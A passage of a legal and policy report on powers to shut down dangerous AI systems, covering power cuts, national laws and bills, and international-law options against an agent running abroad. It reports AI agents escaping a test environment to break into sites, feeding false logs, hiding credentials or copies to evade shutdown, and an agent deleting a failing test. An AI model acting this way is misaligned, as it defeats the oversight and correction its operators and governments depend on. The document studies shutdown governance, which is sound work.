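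### Cutting the power

Cutting the electricity looks like the obvious last resort when nobody can or will stop the software. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, conclude that American officials could not now do this both quickly and lawfully. They place it last in a series of six steps, each of which can fail:

1. The developer or the business using the system detects the problem. The system may conceal what it is doing, or nobody may be watching closely enough.
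2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the system or revokes its credentials. An agent may hold other credentials that no human knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. Copies may already be running on computers it does not control.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the site. The operator may refuse or be unreachable, and a court order takes time.
5. Officials compel network companies to disconnect the site. They have to reach many private firms, any missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or poorly suited to the task.
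6. A utility or grid operator cuts the power. Backup power may keep the site running, or the agent may use computers outside the United States.

In the paper's example, a medium-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. The agent gains unauthorised access to hospitals and utilities while giving the firm false logs. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent or the computers it runs on, so the developer cannot do what Anthropic did in June.

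Officials would first have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible. Cutting the building off from its grid connection might then achieve little, because on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connections in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues consider a court order the most realistic route if the companies involved do not act voluntarily.

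They accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. Their argument is about a lesser danger, in which officials would probably still feel bound by the law. The physical obstacles would remain in either case.

The paper also assumes an agent that cannot quickly move to other computers. If the agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than officials can find it and issue an order, cutting the power would probably not stop the agent but would interrupt service to the building's other customers.

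## Who may order an AI shutdown under present and proposed law

A law can require an AI company to build in a way to stop its system, and it can give officials the power to order a stop. Some laws and bills do only one of these. A US Senate bill of September 2026 would require a kill switch but leave its use to the company. A Korean law lets officials demand an emergency shutdown but doesn't require any company to build a way to carry one out.

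A company deciding whether to shut down its own system has a reason to hesitate, because it loses money by stopping. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, an official who wants to halt a system has to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked.

### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez reviewed forty instruments that govern AI, from statutes to technical standards and companies' safety policies. He looked for powers to order a halt, duties to carry one out and duties to build systems that can be halted. Only seven instruments contain a binding provision of any of these kinds: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's AI law, two Korean acts, two sets of Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act.

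The proportion depends on how the laws are counted. Thirteen of the 40 are American state laws on companion chatbots, all addressing how a chatbot deals with a distressed user. Counting those thirteen as one entry would make the proportion seven out of 28. The survey also leaves out general laws and the rules for particular activities such as driving, so it does not cover every power a government could use against an AI system. For example, it omits the export controls behind the June 2026 directive.

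Only three of the seven apply to a system while it is running: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's law and the older of the two Korean acts. The rest provide for stopping a service or a particular use. California's AI Transparency Act has the narrowest effect. If a developer knows that a customer has altered a licensed system so that it can no longer disclose that its content comes from AI, the developer must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

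California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report when a model deceives them to escape their controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Neither law gives anyone the power to interrupt the model. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the President signed with executives of six technology companies on 29 September 2026, recommends audits and internal controls but does not address halting a model.

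### The European Union

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that decide which emergency patients a hospital treats first. The maker of such a system must let the person in charge of it interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. Article 26 requires the hospital to suspend use and inform the regulator if it has reason to think the system endangers patients. Perez points out that no public authority may itself press the stop button.

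In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so Article 14 may not bind companies until December 2027 or later.

Regulators decide whether the system may stay on the market. Under Article 79, a national regulator that finds a system both dangerous and in breach of the Act must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most fifteen working days. A recall can include disabling a system that customers already use. Fifteen working days is fast for product regulation, but an agent breaking into other companies' computers could do a lot of damage in that time.

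The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, the large models that other companies build products on. Article 93 lets it require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce this with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 allows the Commission to act "where necessary and appropriate", which is a loose condition. The same article sets a higher bar for a milder measure. Before the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, it must have evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. The text leaves unclear whether removing a model requires as much evidence. It would be strange if the Commission needed less evidence to remove a model than to have it made safer, and a court would probably read the general EU principle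 of proportionality into the stronger power.

Many developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice for these models. It commits them to withdraw a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable, but each developer decides for itself which risks are acceptable.

### Vietnam, Korea and China

According to Perez, Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility for stopping AI systems more completely than any other national law he examined. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies may also order a temporary suspension or a recall "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail to act.

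Systems that were already running when the law took effect have twelve months to comply, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance. During that period, the state may ask for any of these systems to be suspended if it decides that the system poses a risk of serious harm, even if no harm has occurred.

Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows the head of any central government agency to require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". Whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause to refuse. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a company without one would seem to have good cause.

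Perez doubts that the Korean power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no institution exists to exercise it. A newer Korean AI act, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to end a violation of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. The newer act also provides for funding research into how to implement the older act's emergency shutdown, which suggests that the government does not yet know how to do it.

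China's rules serve mainly to control information. Its 2023 measures on generative AI allow regulators to order a provider to suspend its service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. Separate measures on AI services that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July 2026. They require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the records, and they allow regulators to order a stop if the provider refuses to make corrections.

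The companion measures also require providers to notify users before a service ends, which few of the other laws do. The requirement is sensible because lonely people may depend on the product.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal is the American AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a duty to build a switch and a power to order its use. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists it as H.R. 9917 and showed it in committee in late August. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

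The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It would apply to companies that offer such a system through a hosted service and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing answers, cut off a particular user or all users, and shut the system down.

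These thresholds exclude small firms but leave gaps. The medium-sized firm in the Brown University example, which adapts a licensed model and loses control of it, would probably earn too little to be covered. Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

#### What would trigger an order

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

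- Interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

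Ten deaths is a clear threshold, but the loss-of-control clause sets no minimum harm. If a programmer asks an agent to repair software and the agent deletes the test that the software keeps failing, it has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. On a literal reading, the Secretary could then act against the whole model. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so a shutdown would be hard to justify in this case, but the Secretary would make the initial judgment.

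In another respect the trigger is narrow, because the incident must already have happened. Evidence of a serious danger would not be enough. The bill would probably not have authorised the June 2026 directive, since officials were worried about what people might do with a model after bypassing its safeguards, not about something the model had done on its own.

The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. In *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presents the bill as following the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI's agents broke in during a test, so OpenAI could argue that no covered incident took place. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before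 OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which may explain why it doesn't address this case more clearly.

#### What would follow an order

The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The company would then have to preserve the model's file and logs, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would have to verify compliance and report to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline for the report.

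The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill lets only the company bring this challenge, so a hospital that had lost a system it relied on would need other grounds to sue.

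The bill requires the department, when it writes its rules, to consider whether to require gentler measures, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version, and whether a halt could disrupt critical infrastructure. But an emergency order from the Secretary only has to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. An order could meet that requirement and still do more harm to hospitals and power companies than the incident itself.

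### Other American proposals

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, but companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Senator Rand Paul objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul thought the open-ended mandate might cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because another study could delay action.

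Paul's objection about scope is reasonable. The House bill's cost and revenue thresholds address it better, although even that bill covers large companies that build a powerful model into another product.

Feldgoise and colleagues also cite Senate bill S. 5417, which is probably Kennedy's, and another House bill, from Representative Tom Kean. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Congress had no timetable for voting on Kennedy's bill, Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, or Senator Josh Hawley's safety bill.

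Two later federal proposals would go beyond switches. On 19 November three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would include emergency authority to stop models that pose "serious and immediate danger", according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Blocking a model before release avoids some of the damage of a shutdown because nobody depends on the model yet, but prior approval does not help with a danger that appears only after release.

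#### California

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in September 2024 that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of their models. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order telling state agencies to advance plans for a kill switch. China Daily's *California governor calls for 'kill switch' for AI models* (2026) reports that the order cited attempts to make biological weapons with AI and attempts by AI agents to hack other companies. Newsom blamed the federal government for failing to regulate and said the stakes were "too high to wait".

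The order gave no one the power to shut down a model. It called for expert recommendations within two months, and the state published them on 18 November. The recommended powers include ordering an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. The governor-elect has said he will work with the legislature on the recommendations from January 2027.

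An immediate shutdown would almost certainly have to take effect before a court could review it. The legislature could limit the delay by requiring an application to a court within six hours, as California's 2013 law on interrupting communications does, although a judge might need longer than that to understand the technical evidence.

### The five questions compared

The table leaves out Kennedy's bill, which gives officials no power to order a stop, and the MONITOR Act, which deals mainly with release. The entries for Vietnam, Korea and China are based on Perez, and those for the SAFE AI Act and California are based on Bureau of AI. A dash means these accounts, or the text of the law or bill, mention no specific rule, though ordinary administrative law may still offer a remedy.

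| Law or proposal | What triggers a halt | Who decides | Who must be told | Who reviews | How service resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 79 to 81 | A dangerous system that breaches the Act | National regulator | The Commission and other member states | The Commission, if a member state objects or it has doubts; courts | The regulator must lift a measure the Commission finds unjustified |
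| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | European Commission | The provider | EU courts | – |
| Vietnam, 2025 law | A serious incident, or a risk of serious harm from an older system | State agencies; companies must also act themselves | The authorities, by the company | – | Suspension is temporary |
| Korea, informatization act | Imminent harm to life or body | Head of any central agency | The company or user who must act | – (the recipient may refuse for good cause) | – |
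| Korea, 2026 AI act | A breach of safety duties, after an investigation | Science minister | The company | – | – |
| China, 2023 measures | Refusal to correct a violation, or a serious case | Regulators | The provider | – | – |
| China, 2026 measures | A major security threat, or refusal to make corrections | The provider or regulators | Users, before a service ends | – | – |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A covered incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | Operators, users and Congress | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court | – |
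| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Serious and immediate danger | Federal government | – | – | – |
| California (recommendations) | An emergency | State government | – | – | – |

Only the EU AI Act requires regulators to notify other countries, and the rule covers only EU members. A national regulator that restricts a dangerous system must inform the Commission and the other member states, which then have three months to object. If one does, the Commission normally has six months to decide whether the restriction is justified. If it is, every member state must restrict the system. Otherwise, the regulator must withdraw the restriction.

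Under the EU procedure, other EU governments can challenge a halt and may get it reversed, whereas ITU members owe one another only notice. The procedure is also slow, since a company could be kept out of a market for nine months before the Commission decides. A government outside the EU has no right to notice, even if its citizens use the same system.

The AI Kill Switch Act would not require the United States to notify other governments of a shutdown order. The company that receives the order would have to notify "each operator or user" as far as practicable, including those outside the United States. A Brazilian hospital that uses the AI system should therefore learn from the company that an American order has cut off its access, even if the Brazilian government has not been notified.

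No instrument that Perez surveyed fully specifies when a halted system may resume. The bill requires that the model be preserved, so it could resume operating, but doesn't require anyone to allow this. An order under the bill would have no expiry date, so it could last until the Secretary lifted it or a court struck it down.

### Unclear triggers and the case for acting anyway

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches while it is still dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

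Their criticism fits some proposals better than others. The AI Kill Switch Act names the official who decides and lists the permitted orders, but these could range from suspending one account to shutting down a model with millions of users, and the loss-of-control clause leaves the official wide discretion over when to act. In Kennedy's bill, the company decides, and the main uncertainty is which products need a switch. The SAFE AI outline and the Californian recommendations have the vaguest triggers. Bureau of AI notes that whoever holds the power would have to judge under pressure what counts as an "emergency" or "serious and immediate danger".

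Supporters answer that the government needs a lawful procedure before it faces a dangerous model. In *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, Lieu calls it "imperative" that the federal government have "clear authority and process" to shut such models down. Moran argues that AI should keep advancing but that people must remain able to control it.

The June directive strengthens their case, because a statute with a defined trigger and a right of appeal would improve on the export rules officials used then. But the AI Kill Switch Act would not stop the government from using those rules again, just as the 2010 cybersecurity bill would have left section 706 in force.

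A precise trigger also has a drawback, because lawmakers cannot foresee every way an AI system might become dangerous. If the list is too strict, officials could be unable to act until ten people have died. A fairly broad trigger would probably work better if it came with a short time limit and prompt court review, so that a mistaken order does not last long. The AI Kill Switch Act has a broad trigger, but it sets no time limit on an order and no deadline for the court's review.

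Officials would also need information that companies hold. Perez therefore proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence that a decision to stop an agent must be based on. He would combine this right with a duty to maintain a means of stopping at every point where someone can halt an agent, and with emergency authority over the infrastructure that agents run on.

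DW objects that the AI Kill Switch Act would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. That is true in the first hours, when only the company can operate the switch. After that, defiance would be expensive, because the bill allows fines of up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. At the maximum rate, a company at the revenue threshold would owe a full year's revenue from the system after 25 days. But the department would have to give notice and hold a hearing before imposing a fine, so the threat of fines would do more to deter a company than to stop a system that was already causing harm.

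### Britain's refusal

The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) leads with the argument that a switch would not protect Britain from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

That argument is strong against a switch that works only in Britain. If a dangerous system ran in an American data centre and attacked British networks, a British minister could not turn it off. But not every dangerous system will be superintelligent or run abroad. A British shutdown power could still apply to copies of a model in British data centres and to companies that sell AI services to British users.

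Section 132 of Britain's Communications Act 2003 lets a minister have a telecommunications provider's network or service suspended to protect public safety or national security, even though much of the traffic comes from other countries. The section probably does not cover an order to switch off an AI model, but the government could use it to cut connections to one, which would also block much other traffic.

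## Halting an AI system that runs in another country

In general, international law lets a government cut its own connections to an AI model abroad but not switch the model off. A state may make laws about harm on its own territory, but it generally may not enforce them in another state without that state's consent. Several of the exceptions require the injured state to show that the other state did something wrong.

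Suppose a company in state A runs an AI agent in a data centre there to find and fix vulnerabilities in its customers' software. The agent begins breaking into hospital networks in state B, although nobody told it to. Surgeons postpone operations and ambulances go to the wrong addresses. A cloud provider in state C runs copies of the agent under licence, and C's public hospitals use them to schedule treatment. Those copies have harmed nobody so far.

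In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*, a 2026 article on the blog EJIL: Talk!, Tsvetelina van Benthem lists several incidents from that year, including one in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website and another in which an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government site. She notes that such incidents have so far involved companies, or companies and governments, but could soon cause disputes between states.

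The table lists B's options, starting with the least intrusive.

| What B might do | Must A have broken international law? | Does it reach the copies in C? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the agent at its own border | No | Only their traffic into B | The agent may find another route |
| Ask A to stop the agent | No | Only if C agrees to a similar request | A may refuse, or lack the power |
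| Invoke A's duty to prevent serious harm | B has to show that A has | Probably not while they are harmless | States disagree about the duty |
| Take countermeasures | Yes | No | A private company runs the agent |
| Plead necessity | No | Only if C suffers no serious harm | It must be the only way |
| Go to the Security Council | No | Yes | The veto |
| Use force in self-defence | Disputed | Hard to justify | There must be an armed attack |

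### Blocking the agent and asking A to stop it

B can block the agent at its own border without anyone's permission. The ITU Constitution lets B suspend traffic from A if it notifies the other members, and human-rights law requires B to keep the block no wider than the danger justifies. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that the right to life makes states responsible for protecting people from being killed or harmed by AI, so B may even be obliged to act. However, that duty gives B no authority inside A.

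A block may also come too late if the agent already has passwords for the hospitals' networks or has rented computers in a fourth country.

B can also pressure the company by banning its products in B or fining its local subsidiary. Diplomats call an unfriendly but lawful response "retorsion". This pressure works best on a company with customers in B. Iran had little such leverage over SpaceX, which has no licensed business there.

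B's next step is to ask A to have the agent switched off and C to pause its copies. A does not have to agree, and it may have no law that lets it order a shutdown, but once B has asked, A can no longer claim ignorance. Parties to the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime must keep a contact point available at all hours, but its role is to help preserve evidence and locate suspects, not to turn systems off.

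### A's duty to prevent serious harm

In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949) it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and gave no warning. A state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights.

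Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence. It requires reasonable efforts, so a state that makes them and fails has not broken it. To rely on it, B would have to show that the harm was serious and affected its legal rights, that A knew or should have known about it, and that A could feasibly have acted but didn't.

The attack on the hospitals is clearly serious. To assess whether it violates B's rights, van Benthem follows the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, under which an operation can violate a state's sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity or interfering with inherently governmental functions. Disrupting public hospitals could do either, especially if patients die or equipment breaks. An agent run by a private company cannot violate sovereignty, because only states have a legal obligation to respect it. The Tallinn experts dealt with this by asking whether the act would have been unlawful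 if A had done it.

State A is probably not at fault in the first hour, when it knows nothing. It comes closer to a breach with each hour that it knows about the attack and leaves the agent running. It cannot excuse itself by saying that its own law gives officials no power over the company, because a state cannot use its domestic law to justify breaking international law.

It is less clear whether A should have regulated the company before anything went wrong. According to Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, states arguably must try to prevent, as well as mitigate, harm that AI agents cause abroad, even by malfunctioning. Opinio Juris (2026) describes a similar duty in the law of war, under which states must regulate how technology companies design military AI but need not guarantee the companies' behaviour. The Tallinn experts, however,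 rejected any general duty to take preventive measures in cyberspace.

The broader reading suits AI better because an agent can finish an attack before a government learns of it, but it is also less settled. The United States and Israel have doubted that even the basic duty already binds states in cyberspace.

C's position is easier to defend. Nobody is using its territory to harm B, and C can say that its copies behave well. B could reply that identical copies may fail in the same way, and that C now knows this. Some lawyers go further and argue from the precautionary principle that states must reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Under that principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against a potentially irreversible harm. It would be a stretch to apply that argument to a scheduling system that has so far worked properly.

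### Countermeasures and the problem of attribution

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break B's obligations to A but is allowed because A broke the law first. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. B must first call on A to comply. Its response must be proportionate and must not involve force, and it should be reversible as far as possible. B must stop when A complies.

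The hardest condition is that A must have committed a wrongful act. A state is responsible for its organs, such as its army, and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Albader (2023) finds that there are always grounds for attribution when a state deploys an autonomous weapon through its armed forces. Just Security seems to take the opposite view, that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state.

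The disagreement is mostly about who runs the system. If A's army had been running the agent, A would probably be responsible even for actions nobody had ordered, just as it is responsible for a soldier who exceeds his orders. Albader notes that a state might then plead force majeure, an event outside its control that made compliance impossible. That plea would be weak for a government that chose to run a system it could not predict, because a state cannot plead force majeure when it accepted the risk.

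Here, a private company runs the agent and A gave it no instructions, so the attack itself is not A's act. But if A knew about the attack and could have stopped it, its failure to do so is itself a wrongful act, and B may respond to that failure. B's response must be proportionate to the failure, which may be a lesser wrong than an attack on hospitals.

B might respond by breaking into the data centre's computers and pausing the agent. Whether this needs any justification depends on whether sovereignty is a binding rule, which states dispute. Britain has argued that it is a general principle, and that a cyber operation does not break international law merely by intruding on another state's sovereignty. Other states treat it as binding. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes the trade-off in such a rule, which protects a state from foreign intrusions but limits its own operations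 abroad. If Britain is right, B is freer to pause the agent, but the agent's intrusion into B may not have violated B's sovereignty either.

Van Benthem assumes that the rule exists. She notes that Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and that such a designation may affect how obligations based on sovereignty apply. If A has done the same, it could argue that B's intrusion was especially serious.

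Pausing the agent would be easier to defend than deleting it. Alexander and Simon distinguish an off-switch, which suspends a system and stores its model and current state, from a kill-switch, which destroys it. They ask whether future AI systems might have legal rights in the United States, but the distinction also matters under the rule that countermeasures should be reversible. A's company can restart a paused agent if B turns out to be wrong about it.

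Even a justified countermeasure against A does not entitle B to interfere with the copies in C, because C has broken no obligation.

### Pleading necessity

In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters. After attempts to save the ship failed, the British government bombed it to burn the remaining oil. No state protested. The International Law Commission later cited the bombing as an example of necessity, which excuses a state for breaking an obligation when it does so to protect itself from a grave danger.

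Necessity suits B's case because it does not require anyone else to have done wrong. B need not prove who controlled the agent or what A knew. In return, the conditions are strict:

- The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril.
- It must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which B owes the obligation, or of the international community.
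- B must not have contributed to the situation.

Working hospitals are an essential interest, and the danger to patients is already present. B would have more difficulty showing that halting the system is "the only way" to protect them. If B could block the agent's traffic effectively, or if A's officials could reach the company within the hour, B would have to take that route instead. Hungary lost on similar grounds in 1997. It had suspended work on a dam project with Czechoslovakia because it feared environmental damage, and the International Court of Justice held that the danger was not imminent and that Hungary had other means of dealing with it.

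If A does not answer and the agent gets around every block, B could make a good case for pausing it in A, at least if doing so did not disable something equally important there. The plea is weaker for the copies in C. Disabling them could cause the same disruption to C's hospitals that B is trying to prevent in its own, and Just Security lists healthcare among the governmental functions for which international law protects AI agents. B would have to show that the copies posed an imminent danger and leave C's hospitals another way to run their schedules.

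Necessity also leaves open whether B must pay for the damage it causes. An innocent cloud provider might therefore be compensated, whereas a tribunal denied any compensation to the company whose Manila cables the US Navy cut in 1898.

The *Torrey Canyon* is a limited precedent because the tanker was a wreck outside any state's territory, and bombing it threatened nobody else's services. Most lawyers would not accept necessity as a reason to bomb a building in another country.

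### Going to the Security Council

The Security Council could in principle solve most of B's legal problems by ordering A and C to switch off the agent and its copies. Article 41 of the UN Charter, which lets the Council order states to interrupt communications, is broad enough to cover such an order. The order would bind both states, and the Council would not have to decide whether A was to blame.

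The UN Security Council can also act fast when its members agree. In August 1990, it condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait the same day. But Just Security notes that geopolitical divisions often prevent it from acting. The United States and China, two of the five states with a veto, are home to most of the leading AI developers. If A were either of them, it could veto a resolution against its own company. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes, but not from votes on binding measures of this kind.

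An order would still depend on A and C to carry it out. If A's government had no power to compel the company, it would need to find such a power quickly.

### Using force

The UN Charter bans force against another state unless the Security Council authorises it or the state using it is defending itself against an armed attack. The International Court of Justice counts only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, judged by their scale and effects. Postponed surgeries would probably not be grave enough, but the effects could be if the agent shut down ventilators and killed dozens of people.

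The agent's lack of human direction is a further difficulty. In 2003 the Court rejected an American claim of self-defence against Iran partly because the United States had not proved that the attacks were aimed specifically at it. By that standard, a malfunction that happened to hit B might not be an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* (Buchan, 2026) treats intention and causation as the deciding issues in such cases, and van Benthem raises the same question about intent for violations of sovereignty.

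To decide causation, a court would ask whether the harm would have occurred without the conduct, and whether the connection was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility (International Law Blog, 2026). The attack on B would not have happened if the company had not run the agent. It is harder to say whether A should have foreseen it, but after the incidents of 2026 a government will find it difficult to claim that nobody could have expected an agent to break into other people's computers.

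Some states also claim a right to strike non-state attackers abroad when the host state is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. Many others reject this doctrine. Terranova (2023), who applies it to AI, suggests removing the word "unable". That change would matter a great deal here, because A's government might be eager to help but unable to stop the agent, and B could otherwise treat that inability as grounds for a strike. Alexander and Simon leave open whether an AI system could count as a non-state actor.

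Force may also be unlawful because self-defence covers only necessary force. If copies of the system elsewhere can continue the attack, bombing the data centre in A would kill people and destroy other customers' work without ending the danger. B could hardly solve this by bombing C as well, since the copies there have attacked nobody.

### Proposals for a joint power to halt

B's best hope is for A and C to act voluntarily, at the same time and within hours. Several proposals would prepare governments to do this or slow AI development so that governments need to do it less often.

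#### An agreement to halt development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. It would create a coalition, led by the United States and China, to limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a model and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Members would check compliance by tracking AI chips and verifying what they were used for.

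MIRI acknowledged that governments lacked the political will for such an agreement. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the usual reason in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This objection to a unilateral pause has much less force against an agreement that would also bind China, provided that each side could detect cheating by the other.

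Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified and independently audited. But chip-based verification would become less reliable if developers learned to build dangerous models with much less computing power.

MIRI's agreement mainly covers models that do not exist yet, so it would not by itself stop the agent in A. But a register of chips would help B learn where copies might be running, and governments that already inspected one another's data centres would probably agree more easily on an emergency halt.

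#### Emergency contacts

*The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, an opinion article, proposes a less ambitious system under the United Nations. Every country would name a 24-hour contact point for AI emergencies. Governments would prepare measures such as slowing high-risk AI services or switching critical infrastructure to manual control, and any extraordinary powers would have to be lawful, proportionate and open to review. The article recommends the UN over a group of allies because an AI emergency would not be confined to the members of an alliance.

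This would be fairly cheap, and governments have some experience with it. UN members opened a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents in May 2024. A contact point would let B reach the right official in A at any hour, which might save lives. But it would not give the official any authority over the company, and C could still prioritize its own hospitals.

A standing organisation could go further. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, compares four models for an international AI organisation and favours one run by governments, with experts and civil society taking part. Governments would probably accept that model more readily than one run by experts, but their rivalries would continue inside the organisation.

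#### Calls from the laboratories

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The statement's 1,171 listed signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories.

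The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. They did not ask for a halt. The statement does not specify who would decide to slow development or how anyone would check that it had slowed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he wanted companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

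AI companies say that competition keeps them from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their situation to a game in which each player does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, but all would do better if everyone held back. Companies can still halt some work by themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced his company to pause its model training.

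In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more specific about enforcement in *An Alien Mind*. He argued that no laboratory had solved monitoring and alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. According to AInauten's summary, he wants companies' safety commitments to become requirements enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Mowshowitz (2026) reads him as promising that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if it has to, but saying that others must be bound as well.

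Alex Bores, a New York legislator, responded that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while their lobbyists do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. The criticism is fair, since Pachocki recommends outside audits as one means of enforcement, but it does not show that he is wrong about the danger.

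*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) treats warnings of this kind as a reason for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. In July 2026 the UN brought its 193 member states together in Geneva for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but Brookings (2026) found that the summer's summits revealed a widening divide between the United States and China. Governments could use the Dialogue, a forum for discussion, to negotiate rules for an emergency halt, but it has no power to order one.

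## Does the telecommunications precedent support an AI shutdown power?

The telecommunication treaties almost certainly let a government block a foreign AI service at its own border. They give weaker support for a power to shut down the AI systems themselves, and the way governments have used their treaty rights is a good reason to draft any such power carefully.

### Cutting off a foreign service at the border

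The argument from existing law has two premises and a conclusion:

1. ITU members may cut off private telecommunications that appear dangerous or unlawful, and may suspend any kind of international traffic.
2. A user's questions to an AI model abroad, and the model's answers, are telecommunications.
3. A government may therefore cut them off.

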